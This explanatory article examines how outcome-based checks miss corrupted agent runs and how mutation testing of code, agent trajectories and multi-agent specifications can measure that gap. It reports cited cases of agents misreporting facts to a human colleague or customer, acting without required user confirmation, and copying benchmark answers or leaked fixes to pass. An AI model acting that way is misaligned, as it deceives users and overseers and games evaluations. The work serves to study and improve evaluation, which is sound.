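# Measuring Whether Outcome-Based Checks Detect Corrupted Reasoning in AI Agents

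## Agent runs, final-answer checks and corrupted reasoning

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a database query, a web search or a code editor, and choosing each next action based on what the tools return. Developers and researchers mostly grade agents by the outcome of a run. They compare the final answer with a key, check that a database ends up with the required contents, or run a test suite on the code the agent wrote. These outcome checks are easy to run and repeatable, but they also pass some runs in which the agent skipped a mandatory step, made up a fact or drew a bad inference and still reached the correct outcome. Software engineers have a similar problem with their tests. One way they address it is mutation testing, in which they plant known faults in a program and count how many the tests detect. Researchers have begun to do the same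 with agents.

### A refund without the eligibility check

The full record of a run is its trajectory (also called a "transcript" or "trace"). It contains the user's request, a series of steps and the final reply. Each step consists of a thought, a tool call and the observation the tool returned. Trajectories are long. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, generates thousands of them in its evaluations, each equivalent to dozens of pages of text.

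Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk whose trajectories are short enough to follow by eye. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure. Take a customer who wants her money back for an €80 order that qualifies for a full refund. A correct run makes six calls:

1. `get_customer`, to verify who she is
2. `lookup_order`, which returns the item and the €80 total
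3. `get_policy`, for the refund rules on that item
4. `check_eligibility`, which returns the amount the agent may refund
5. `issue_refund`, for €80
6. `reply`, to tell her the money is on its way

Without the fourth call, the payment still goes through, because the refund tool doesn't check eligibility. It checks only that the order exists, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the amount is positive and no larger than the order total. The customer gets the same €80 and the same message, even though the agent never confirmed eligibility, which the procedure required it to do before moving any money.

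Mohammadi calls a fault like this silent because the agent still produces the required outcome. The same omission is loud when it makes the outcome wrong. For example, if the shop charges a 10% restocking fee, the authorised refund is €72, and an agent that skips the check and refunds the full €80 sends €8 too much.

### What each outcome check reads

An end-state check compares the final state of the environment with the required state. The best-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final database is correct, and they also search the agent's messages for required strings, such as a sum of money the customer asked about. The database comparison can't detect whether an agent skipped an eligibility lookup, because a lookup doesn't change the database. Yao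 and colleagues acknowledge that passing may be necessary but not sufficient for success, and give the example of an agent that issues a return without the user's explicit confirmation.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduced a ten-domain benchmark that still grades by exact match on the final database. The paper's comparison with related work lists one broader variant, AppWorld, whose tests also check for collateral damage, meaning changes the agent should not have made. Even these tests miss a skipped lookup, because skipping it doesn't change the database.

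The usual outcome check for coding agents is a test suite. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a real issue from a Python repository, and a solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*). The suite runs only the final code, so it can't show where that code came from. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-bench agents that could find the fix in a future version of the codebase, stored in its version history. A patch copied from there would pass the same tests as one the agent worked out itself.

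Checking against an answer key is narrower still, because it tests only for one string. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), benchmarks either require the whole response to match the key or look for the key inside a longer response. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, gave research agents 15 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions with short answers, and five new ones in the same style. They list shortcuts that still produce a matching answer, including taking it from a picture's caption without analysing the picture, or from a paper's abstract without opening the paper. Kirgis and colleagues report another, in which web-browsing agents came across the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers out of it.

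A reply-only judge is a language model that grades a run from the user's request and the agent's final reply, without reading the steps or the end state. In Anthropic's example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. An end-state check catches this, but a reply-only judge can rely only on the wording. In the refund case, the request and reply are identical word for word whether or not the agent checks eligibility. The judge therefore receives the same input for both runs, and a better prompt or a stronger model would not help it tell them apart.

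### What counts as corruption

People who complain that a passing run was "bad" can mean at least four different things, and the numbers in this field make little sense unless those meanings are kept separate.

One kind of corrupted step breaks a rule, like the unchecked refund. Another rests on a false or invented fact. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an airline case from τ-bench in which a customer falsely claimed Gold membership. The agent, running on GPT-5, looked her up, and the tool returned "regular". The agent then handed the case to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The run earned full reward because the grading required only that the agent look her up and leave the database unchanged. The colleague received a false record that could have led to compensation she was not due.

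Both faults can occur in a single run that still leaves the database in the required state. Cao and colleagues describe a Kimi-K2-Thinking agent that moved a passenger to the right flights but told him that one departed at 5 pm, when the tool output listed 23:00. When the system rejected the payment method he had chosen for his refund, the agent switched to another without asking him, although the policy requires explicit confirmation.

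An invalid inference that reaches the right answer is harder to spot. Suppose the support agent had no eligibility tool and had to work out for itself whether a customer was owed a refund. It reads, correctly, that the item has a 30-day refund window and that the customer bought it 20 days ago. It then concludes that she is owed a refund because her order is under €100. Every observation is accurate and the conclusion is true, but the policy doesn't depend on the order's value, and the same reasoning would approve a refund for a €40 order from last year. Gritta and colleagues note that errors can also cancel out. Cao and colleagues, who audit what agents do and what they tell users, acknowledge that their method cannot detect this kind of fault. An auditor would need the agent's written reasoning and would have to assume that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

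Finally, some runs are merely wasteful. An agent that looks up the same order three times wastes time and money, but it has broken no rule, invented nothing and made no invalid inference. Cao and colleagues score redundant calls under efficiency and do not let them disqualify a success. That seems right, so waste alone does not make a run corrupted here; at least one step must break the stated procedure, contradict the evidence the agent had, or rest on an invalid inference. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Lucky Pass" for coding runs that succeed through blind retries, repeated regressions, missing verification or a disordered sequence of work. By the definition used here, blind retries are waste, and missing verification is corruption only if the agent's instructions required it to verify. The rate of Lucky Passes therefore does not measure the rate of corrupted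 passes.

Whether a run counts as corrupted depends on what the procedure requires, so more of the same runs will count as corrupted under a stricter specification. In one of Mohammadi's planted faults, the agent fetches the order a second time instead of the refund policy. The extra lookup is harmless, but the agent was required to read the policy and never did. Gritta and colleagues asked an agent running on GPT-4.1 for the total points scored by Formula One drivers over 28 in a particular race. It gathered the data properly and got the right total, but it lost marks because it added up the points without the code interpreter, which their checklist made compulsory. Whether the interpreter should have been compulsory is debatable, and they leave that open.

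Anthropic's engineers found that requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated. They advise that it is often better to grade what an agent produces than the path it takes. This is sound advice about unusual routes, but their own sample grader for a refund agent requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, as well as checking that the refund went through. An agent may freely replace steps that serve only to reach the outcome, but some steps, such as identity checks, are obligatory whatever the outcome.

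### Miss rate and corrupt-pass share

Two numbers can describe how badly an outcome check does. The miss rate is the share of corrupted runs that pass the check. The corrupt-pass share is the share of passing runs that are corrupted. They have the same numerator but different denominators.

Take 1,000 runs, of which 20% are corrupted. The check passes 60% of the corrupted runs and 90% of the clean ones.

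| | Check passes | Check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted runs | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Clean runs | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| All runs | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%, so the check misses most corrupted runs. The corrupt-pass share is 120 out of 840, or 14.3%, so most runs that pass are not corrupted. A reader who sees only one of these figures may misjudge the other.

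In general,

corrupt-pass share = c·m / (c·m + (1−c)·p)

where c is the share of all runs that are corrupted, m is the miss rate, and p is the share of clean runs that pass. The numerator counts corrupted passes and the denominator counts all passes, each as a fraction of all runs.

The term p is below 1 because an agent can follow every rule and still fail the task, and because a grader can reject good work. Anthropic describes a benchmark that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench.

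Even with the miss rate fixed at 60%, the corrupt-pass share depends heavily on how many runs are corrupted. It is 3.4% if 5% of runs are corrupted and 40% if half are. It also depends on task difficulty. If 20% of runs are corrupted, as before, but the tasks are so hard that clean runs pass only 45% of the time, a quarter of all passes are corrupt. If corrupted runs pass as often as clean ones (m = p), the corrupt-pass share equals the share of all runs that are corrupted (c), so a pass carries no information about whether the run was sound.

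Medical testing uses the same measures. If a failing grade counts as a positive result, the miss rate is one minus the test's sensitivity, and the corrupt-pass share is the false omission rate. Mohammadi leads with sensitivity and specificity because they do not depend on how common faults are. In a testbed where 300 of 400 runs are faulty by design, a measure that did depend on this would reveal little about real use. An experimenter who plants faults can estimate m for those faults, but needs c and p to draw any conclusion about the passes a real agent produces. Auditing only passing runs gives the corrupt-pass share, from which m can be calculated only if c and p are known.

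### Who relies on passing runs

Corrupt passes affect anyone who uses passing runs. Developers and buyers rank models by pass rate, and removing corrupt passes can change the ranking. Cao and colleagues judged between 27% and 78% of successes corrupt, depending on the model and domain, and when they removed those runs, two of their three models swapped places on retail tasks. Companies also use benchmark scores to help decide whether to release or deploy an agent. Passing runs are used as training data too. Sahoo and colleagues point out that collections of coding trajectories such as SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith commonly keep the runs that passed and treat them all as equally good examples, so a model trained on them may learn the bad habits along with the correct fixes.

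Kirgis and colleagues argue that a score does not show how the agent earned it. People still infer from the score first that the agent has the capability, then that the capability will carry over to real work, and finally that the agent is safe to deploy. Any of these inferences can be wrong while the score stays the same. To the objection that only outcomes matter, they reply that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the setting changed slightly.

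The refund example gives some support to both positions. The customer with the €80 order lost nothing, but an agent with the same habit would also refund an order past its refund window, because the refund tool would not stop it. An ordinary end-state check would catch the habit if the benchmark included such orders. The best argument for outcome checks is that, with enough variation in the tasks, some hidden faults will produce a wrong end state. More variation would not help detect the error with the passenger who heard the wrong departure time, because the airline's database does not record what the agent told him.

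## How mutation testing scores a test suite

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. Any fault the tests miss points to a gap in the suite. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces the idea to a student paper Richard Lipton wrote in 1971.

### Four mutants of a refund function

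Suppose a shop calculates its refunds with this Python function:

```python
def refund(total, fee, days):
    amount = total - fee
    if days > 30:
        amount = 0
    if amount < 0:
        amount = 0
    return amount
```

The function deducts a restocking fee, pays nothing after day 30, and never returns a negative amount. Its test suite has two tests. Test A requires `refund(80, 8, 20)` to return 72, and test B requires `refund(80, 8, 45)` to return 0.

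The tester first runs the suite on the original program, which has to pass. The tool then applies its mutation operators, which are rules such as "replace a minus with a plus" or "replace `<` with `<=`". Each place where an operator fits yields one mutant. Here are four of them:

| Mutant | Change | Test A (expects 72) | Test B (expects 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | `total - fee` → `total + fee` | 88 | 0 | killed |
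| Day-30 | `days > 30` → `days >= 30` | 72 | 0 | survived |
| One-euro | the last `amount = 0` → `amount = 1` | 72 | 0 | survived |
| Zero | `amount < 0` → `amount <= 0` | 72 | 0 | survived |

Test A kills the plus mutant, because one failing test is enough. The day-30 mutant wrongly refuses refunds on day 30 and survives because no test uses that day. A new test that requires `refund(80, 8, 30)` to return 72 would kill it. The one-euro mutant pays out €1 when the fee is larger than the order total. A test that requires `refund(5, 8, 20)` to return 0 would kill it.

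No test can kill the zero mutant. It behaves differently from the original only when the amount is exactly 0, and then it sets 0 to 0. A mutant like this, with different code but the same behaviour, is an equivalent mutant. Since it contains no fault, the standard formula, which Guizzo, Sarro and colleagues (2021) give in *Sentinel*, leaves it out of the denominator:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

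The two original tests score 1/(4 − 1), or 33%. Adding the two extra tests raises the suite's score to 3/3, or 100%. The suite's miss rate on the planted faults is one minus its mutation score.

### The two assumptions behind small faults

A program has far more possible faults than any tool could plant, so mutation testing plants only small ones. The justification comes from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) and rests on two assumptions.

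The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write programs that are nearly correct. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) define this to mean that either the program is correct or some program "close" to it is. If the hypothesis is true, a good enough test suite can establish that a program is correct. Suppose the program passes every test, and every nearby program that behaves differently fails at least one. A correct program would pass every test, so none of those nearby programs is correct, and the original must be.

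Even the nearby programs are too many to try, since they include every combination of small changes. The second assumption, the coupling effect, is that tests that detect simple errors also detect most complex ones. Under this assumption, a tool can make one change at a time.

Decent evidence supports the coupling effect among planted faults. Jia and Harman describe experiments in which Jeff Offutt took tests that killed the single-change mutants of small programs and ran them on mutants with two or three changes. The tests killed over 99% of those as well. Budd and colleagues proved a version of the effect for decision tables, which are simple programs that match yes-or-no conditions to actions. Their proof requires, among other things, that every rule in the table lead to a different set of actions. They show that the result can fail without that condition by giving two tables that behave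 differently but produce the same actions on eight test inputs that kill every mutant of the first table.

However, Offutt's experiments used complex mutants, which combine several small changes, and a programmer's complex mistake may not resemble such a combination. Whether mutants can stand in for real faults is a separate empirical question.

### What a test must do to kill a mutant

Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, set out three conditions that a fault must meet to cause a visible failure. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) discusses a fourth, which concerns the test itself. The refund function can illustrate all four:

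- **Reach.** The test must execute the faulty code. Tests A and B never reach the one-euro mutant's changed line, because neither has a fee larger than the total.
- **Infect.** The faulty code must produce a wrong internal state. A test with a fee of 0 would reach the plus mutant's fault, but 80 + 0 and 80 − 0 are the same.
- **Propagate.** The wrong state must change the output. When test B runs on the plus mutant, the amount is briefly 88 instead of 72. The 30-day rule then overwrites it with 0, which is the correct answer.
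- **Reveal.** The test must look at the part of the output that is wrong. If test A required only that the refund be positive, the plus mutant's 88 would pass.

For a short program, a tester can work out in advance which inputs will kill a mutant. Every test reaches the plus mutant's fault, but the state is wrong only if the fee isn't 0, and the error reaches the output only if the order is no more than 30 days old. A test must meet both conditions to kill the mutant. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) works out the conditions for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, A and B. The function first stores A, then replaces it with B if B is smaller. A mutant that first stores B returns the wrong number only if B is larger than A, because otherwise B is the right answer.

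Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, investigated which of these conditions fails in practice. They used drastic mutants that delete the whole body of a method and, where necessary, return a fixed value instead. In 15 open-source Java projects they collected 312 such mutants that the tests reached but did not kill. Comparing the program's state with and without each deletion gave them the cause:

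| Why the mutant survived | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No test input produced a wrong state | 114 | 37% |
| The wrong state never reached the test's own code | 115 | 37% |
| The wrong state reached the test, which did not check it | 83 | 27% |

Their example of an unchecked state is a counter that records how many times items have been added to a set. The test adds an item, then checks the size of the set but not the counter, which it can also access. If the counting method is deleted, the counter stays at 0 when it should be 1, and the test still passes.

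Each cause needs a different fix. If no input produces a wrong state, the suite needs new inputs. If the state is wrong but the error disappears before it reaches the test, a tester can call the method directly. If the error reaches the test, adding one assertion is enough.

The same distinction applies to the agent runs described earlier. The skipped eligibility check on the €80 order does not propagate, while the wrong departure time propagates but the database check does not reveal it.

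### Strong mutation, weak mutation and coincidental correctness

The method described so far is strong mutation, in which a test kills a mutant only if the final output differs from the original's. In 1982 William Howden proposed weak mutation, which compares the mutant with the original just after the changed piece of code has run. Test B kills the plus mutant under weak mutation, because the amount is 88 in one version and 72 in the other, but not under strong mutation, because both versions return 0.

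Howden aimed to save computing time, since a tool that compares intermediate states need not run every mutant to the end. However, some tests then get credit for detecting errors that never reach the output. Jia and Harman report that weak mutation can therefore lead to less effective test suites, although in experiments on small programs it was a reasonable substitute for strong mutation in most common cases.

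Weak mutation can also kill a mutant that has nothing wrong with it. On test B, the amount is 0 when the program reaches `if amount < 0`. The original comparison is false, but the zero mutant's comparison, `amount <= 0`, is true. A tool that compares the two versions at this point counts the mutant as killed. A tool that compares them after the whole `if` statement finds no difference, because the amount is 0 in both. Jia and Harman describe variants that compare the versions after an expression, a statement or a larger block of code, and the choice affects how many harmless differences the tool counts.

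Test B's correct answer on the plus mutant is an example of coincidental correctness, in which a program's internal state is wrong but its output is right. Some researchers use the term more loosely for any passing test that executes faulty code, even if the state stays correct.

Abou Assi and colleagues measured how often this happens with real bugs. They used Defects4J, a collection of 395 bugs from six Java libraries, each with its fix. They compared the buggy code with the fix to write checkers that print a message when a test reaches the bug and when the bug produces a wrong state. Across all the bugs, 930 test runs failed. In another 35,466, the bug produced a wrong state but the test still passed, so about 97% of the runs with a wrong state passed.

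One library, Closure, accounts for most of those runs. Without it, the figure is still about 88%. But a suite needs only one failing test to detect a bug, so the suites did not miss 88% or 97% of the bugs. A benchmark, however, usually grades an agent run once, with a single outcome check, so the figure per run is the closer comparison, though there is no reason to expect agents' errors to disappear at the same rate as errors in Java code.

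Errors disappear when a later operation discards the information that would have exposed them. The refund function does this after day 30, when it turns every possible amount into 0. Taking a remainder discards less, but it can still hide an error. Dividing the numbers 1 to 5 by 3 gives only three different remainders, so a program that wrongly stores 4 instead of 1 still gets a remainder of 1. Abou Assi and colleagues found that wrong states in passing runs went through longer stretches of code, with more conditions and remainders, than those in failing runs. Coincidental correctness was also more common in tests that exercised more of the program. Closure's tests call 734 methods on average, compared with nine for the library with the narrowest tests.

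### Why nobody can identify every equivalent mutant

To compute a mutation score, a tester has to know which surviving mutants are equivalent to the original program. *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Nica and Wotawa, 2012) explains that this requires deciding whether two programs behave identically, which no algorithm can do for every pair of programs.

No algorithm can always tell whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program. Suppose a function runs any program Q and then returns 0, and a mutant of that function returns 1 instead. If Q eventually stops, the two versions return different numbers. If Q runs forever, neither version returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. An algorithm that could always recognise equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

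Budd and colleagues also concluded that no automatic method can always produce tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant. If such a method existed, one could decide whether any mutant was equivalent by running those tests and checking whether it survived, but no algorithm can decide equivalence in general.

Many individual cases are still easy. One technique compiles the original and the mutant and checks whether the compiler produces identical files. Nica and Wotawa instead translate both programs into equations and use a solver to look for an input on which their outputs differ. If the solver finds one, the mutant is not equivalent. If it finds none, the mutant may still not be equivalent, because the translation covers only a limited number of passes through each loop and the programs might diverge later.

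Estimates of the share of mutants that are equivalent vary widely. Jia and Harman give a range of 10% to 40%, and *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%. Mutants written by hand seem to be equivalent less often. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser, 2024) examined 18,223 mutants that students wrote in a game where players compete to plant and detect faults. Tests killed all but 1,628, so at most 8.9% were equivalent.

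Human judgement does not reliably settle the remaining cases. Nearly two-thirds of the players could not identify equivalent mutants accurately, and *Cerebro* (2021) cites early research in which people misjudged about 20% of mutants. The work is also slow. Straubinger and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 15 minutes per mutant.

The range that Jia and Harman report is wide enough to change a suite's score substantially. Suppose a suite kills 60 of 100 mutants. If 10 of the 100 are equivalent, the score is 60/90, or 67%. If 40 are equivalent, it is 60/60, or 100%.

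Researchers handle equivalent mutants in different ways. Guizzo and colleagues note that people usually treat every mutant as non-equivalent, which makes the score too low. *Mutant reduction evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also leaves equivalent mutants in, on the grounds that nobody can identify them all. *Cerebro* combines developers' tests with automatically generated ones and assumes that any mutant that survives them all is equivalent. That can make the score too high, because some survivors may be real faults that no available test detects. A published mutation score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the survivors were treated. Agents pose a further difficulty because a changed run can break the procedure without changing the outcome.

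### How easy and repeated mutants distort the score

The formula gives every non-equivalent mutant the same weight, although some are much more informative about a test suite than others. *Mutation Analysis* (Gopinath, Görz and Groce, 2022) calls a mutant trivial if any test that reaches the changed code kills it. For example, any test that checks the refund would kill a mutant of the refund function that returns nothing. Adding ten such mutants would raise the original two-test suite's score from 33% to 85% (11/13), but the suite would still have no test for day 30 or for a fee larger than the total.

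Duplicate mutants, which are killed by exactly the same tests, distort the score in a different way. They raise it if the suite detects the repeated fault and lower it otherwise. For example, as long as `days` is a whole number, changing `days > 30` to `days > 29` has the same effect as changing it to `days >= 30`. Both mutants refuse a refund on day 30. Including both would lower the two-test suite's score from 1/3 to 1/4, because the missing test would count against it twice. Adding that test would kill both mutants, so it would also count twice in the suite's favor.

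The plus mutant is redundant in a less obvious way. In the four-test suite, the day-30 test and the large-fee test also kill it, so a tester who has written either one learns nothing more from it. If the tester removes the plus mutant and the equivalent zero mutant, two mutants remain. The original suite kills neither, so its score falls from 33% to 0%.

Laurent, Ventresque and colleagues (2016) automate this kind of pruning in *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT*. Their algorithm first discards surviving mutants and duplicates. It then repeatedly keeps the mutant whose killing guarantees that the most others are also killed, and drops those others, until every mutant has been kept or dropped. They cite studies in which such pruning left 9% or 10% of the Java mutants from one tool and 1% of the C mutants from another. Most of the mutants counted in a raw score can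 therefore add nothing to the assessment.

The score also depends on the choice of operators. PIT, a popular mutation tool for Java, replaced `<` only with `<=`, although earlier research had found that testing a comparison properly requires three different mutants. Laurent and colleagues built a broader set of operators and checked whether tests chosen to kill PIT's usual mutants also killed the new ones. In 11% to 62% of the classes, depending on the project, the broader set contained faults that PIT's mutants had not captured.

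## Three ways to plant faults in an agent

A tester who mutates an ordinary program can change only its code. A tester working with an agent can change any of three things: the record of a finished run, a run in progress, or the specification that every run starts from, which covers the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and handoffs to other agents. This choice determines what the resulting score measures.

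| Design | What the experimenter edits | What happens next | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited replay | One step of a recorded run | A script replays the tool calls | How well the check detects the fault |
| Live corruption | A step or tool result during a run | The agent continues from the error | The agent's recovery and the check's detection together |
| Specification mutation | Tools, permissions, handoffs or instructions | The agent runs a test suite from the start | Whether the suite detects a broken system |

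### Edited replay

Mohammadi used edited replay to plant the faults in the refund desk. A scripted agent first completes the case correctly. The injector then changes one step in the agent's list of tool calls and runs the new list in a fresh copy of the environment. The tools actually run, so nobody has to write their outputs by hand. For example, if the edit swaps the product code for an invented one, the policy lookup fails and the failure appears in the record.

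Each edit breaks only one thing. For example, when the injector removes the eligibility check, it sets the refund to the order total, which the agent has already seen, so that the run doesn't also contain an invented amount. The experimenter knows which step is wrong and has the clean parent for comparison, so the runs need no human labelling. The agent's behaviour is fixed, so its skill can't explain why a check misses the fault.

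The drawback is that later steps don't react to the fault. A real agent whose policy lookup failed would probably try again, but the script continues as if the lookup had succeeded. The final reply can also contradict the edited steps. On the order with a restocking fee, the edited run refunds €80, but the reply still tells the customer she will get €72. This mismatch occurs in 75 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs and gives any judge that reads the steps an extra clue. When Mohammadi ran a real agent on the same desk, it stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies.

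### Live corruption

In live corruption, the agent itself has to deal with the error. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed interceptors between agents and the resources they use. An interceptor can delay a tool's response, replace it with a corrupted one, send a request to the wrong agent, or override a guardrail (a check meant to block requests that break policy). They applied ten such faults to five applications, with five inputs each. With a fault-free run of every input, that made 275 runs.

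A planted fault may fail to take effect, so each faulty run was compared with the clean run of the same input. A forced loop had to produce at least three identical tool calls, and an oversized response had to be more than 1.3 times the normal size. Slow handoffs between agents were harder to confirm. The injector added about 15 seconds, but the measured difference ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower because the receiving agent's own working time varied.

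These are faults in the agent's surroundings, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from reasoning errors. Suppose an interceptor changes the order total from €80 to €60 and the agent refunds €60. The outcome is wrong, but the agent followed the evidence it had, so its reasoning is not corrupted by the definition used here. To test corrupted reasoning, an experimenter has to change the agent's own steps.

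Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted faults in chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. They didn't show the model the whole altered chain and ask for an answer in a new turn, because it could then have solved the question again from scratch.

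The agent may ignore the altered step, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer, so a check's score depends partly on the agent. Suppose an experimenter corrupts 100 runs, the agent recovers in 60, and an outcome check rejects 30 of the other 40. The check has passed 70 of the 100 corrupted runs, but only 10 of the 40 in which the error affected the outcome. A more capable agent would recover more often, and more corrupted runs would pass the same check, so the experimenter needs to report the recovery rate separately.

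### Eight operators for reasoning agents

The operators below work in both designs. Six come from Mohammadi. The altered number and the reversed inference are adapted from Jia and Mu to fit the refund desk.

| Operator | Example | Is the refund still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped precondition | The agent refunds the order without checking eligibility | Yes at full price, no if a fee applies |
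| Invented argument | It requests the policy for a product code that no tool returned | Yes |
| Ignored observation | The eligibility check authorises €72 and the agent refunds €80 | No |
| Wrong tool | It looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes |
| Altered number | The order is 20 days old and the agent writes "70 days" | Depends on whether it acts on the number |
| Reversed inference | It notes that day 20 is inside the 30-day window, then concludes that the refund is too late | Depends on whether it acts on the conclusion |
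| Unsupported claim | The reply promises a voucher that nobody authorised | Yes |
| Early stop | The agent sends a holding message and never issues the refund | No |

An end-state check can detect faults from the two operators that alter the agent's thoughts in a live run, but not in an edited replay. In a replay, the later tool calls are already fixed, so an altered thought can't change the refund. In a live run, the agent may act on the altered thought and refuse the refund. In either design, the check's overall score depends on how many mutants the experimenter makes with each operator.

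The planted text can also be less natural than a real mistake. Jia and Mu sometimes insert a sentence that confidently asserts a wrong answer, and they acknowledge that no model would write it unprompted. A process check might detect such a sentence by its style alone.

### Specification mutation in ten workflows

Specification mutation is closest to the original technique, because the experimenter changes what the developer wrote and then runs the tests. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines twelve operators that change an agent's prompt, tools, underlying model or context. Some of them, such as deleting an instruction, usually break something, but others may not. Replacing "Summarize the document" with "Condense the document" should make no difference to a good agent, so a test suite that flags this mutant has not necessarily found a fault.

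*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) mutates systems in which several agents share the work. One example is a customer-service workflow with a triage agent, one that answers common questions and one that changes seat bookings. The specification lists which tools each agent may and must not use, and which agents can hand a conversation to which others. If a developer accidentally deletes the handoff from triage to the question-answering agent, seat changes still work, and only a test that includes a common question would reveal the problem.

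They studied ten workflows built with OpenAI's toolkit for agents, containing 49 agents and 47 tools. From each specification they derived a list of obligations: reach every agent, use every permitted tool, make every handoff, and attempt every forbidden tool call. A language model turned each obligation into a user request. There were 403 in all, 13 of them for the customer-service workflow. The four test suites differ only in which requests they include:

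- The developer suite covers agents within two handoffs of the entry point, along with their permitted tools.
- The random suite contains 10% of the requests.
- The task-success suite has one request to reach each agent and one to use a tool for each agent that has any.
- The full suite contains every request, including all the attempts at forbidden calls.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh scored the suites by three kill criteria. The coordination criterion compares the tools the agents used, the handoffs they made and the forbidden calls they attempted, regardless of order. The outcome criterion checks whether the agent completed the task or reported that it couldn't, and also compares the sequence of steps. The forbidden-call criterion is met only if the mutant successfully makes a call that the original specification prohibits.

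Their 14 operators produced 1,873 mutants. To limit the cost, they ran at most 50 per operator in each workflow, or 10 in the largest workflow, which left 1,084 mutants. Testing these took 29,601 agent runs, all with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The suites' mutation scores were:

| Suite | Coordination | Outcome | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
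| Task-success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores by operator, under the outcome criterion, show which faults the smaller suites missed:

| Planted change | Mutants run | Developer suite | Task-success suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a handoff | 40 | 0.769 | 0.564 |
| Redirect a handoff | 96 | 0.684 | 0.474 |
| Reverse a handoff | 36 | 0.857 | 0.771 |
| Add an unwanted handoff | 120 | 0.554 | 0.491 |
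| Remove a permitted tool | 63 | 1.000 | 0.855 |
| Replace a permitted tool with another | 157 | 0.961 | 0.649 |
| Make a tool return errors or malformed data | 80 | 0.726 | 0.258 |
| Rename a tool | 45 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Permit a forbidden tool | 126 | 0.616 | 0.568 |
| Forbid a permitted tool | 63 | 0.968 | 0.651 |
| Remove a restriction without permitting the tool | 126 | 0.280 | 0.200 |
| Remove an agent | 38 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
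| Swap two agents' instructions | 47 | 0.628 | 0.605 |
| Delete an agent's instructions | 47 | 0.378 | 0.324 |

A suite can detect a broken tool only if its requests make an agent use that tool. The task-success suite requests one tool per agent, so it missed about three-quarters of the broken tools. Newly permitted tools are hard to detect because ordinary requests rarely call for a forbidden action. The smaller suites detect this fault only when the agent happens to take that action unasked.

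### What the workflow scores measure

The full suite gets perfect scores by construction, because a mutant counts towards the score only if at least one relevant request in that suite kills it. Under the coordination criterion, this rule excluded 101 of the 1,084 mutants. Some may be harmless, but others may be faults that the full suite missed. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge this and use the full suite only as a reference point for the smaller ones. The gap between the full suite and the smaller ones also reflects the number of tests. In the customer-service workflow, the full suite has 13 requests and the task-success suite has five.

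A more serious limitation is that the task-success suite doesn't grade task success. Its requests imitate the coverage of a typical benchmark, but all three criteria compare the resulting runs with those of the original system or with the list of forbidden calls. Even the outcome criterion uses the sequence of steps, so it isn't an outcome check in the sense used here. On the same requests, a benchmark that checked only the final result could not kill more of these mutants and would probably kill fewer. Of the four conditions for killing a mutant, the study mainly measures whether the requests reach the fault and change the agent's behaviour. The criteria then detect many changes that an outcome check would miss.

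So 0.560 and 0.503 can't serve as estimates of how often outcome checks detect corrupted runs. They are also rates per broken system, not per run. If a suite has ten requests and each independently exposes a fault 10% of the time, the suite kills 65% of the mutants (1 − 0.9¹⁰) but misses the fault in 90% of runs.

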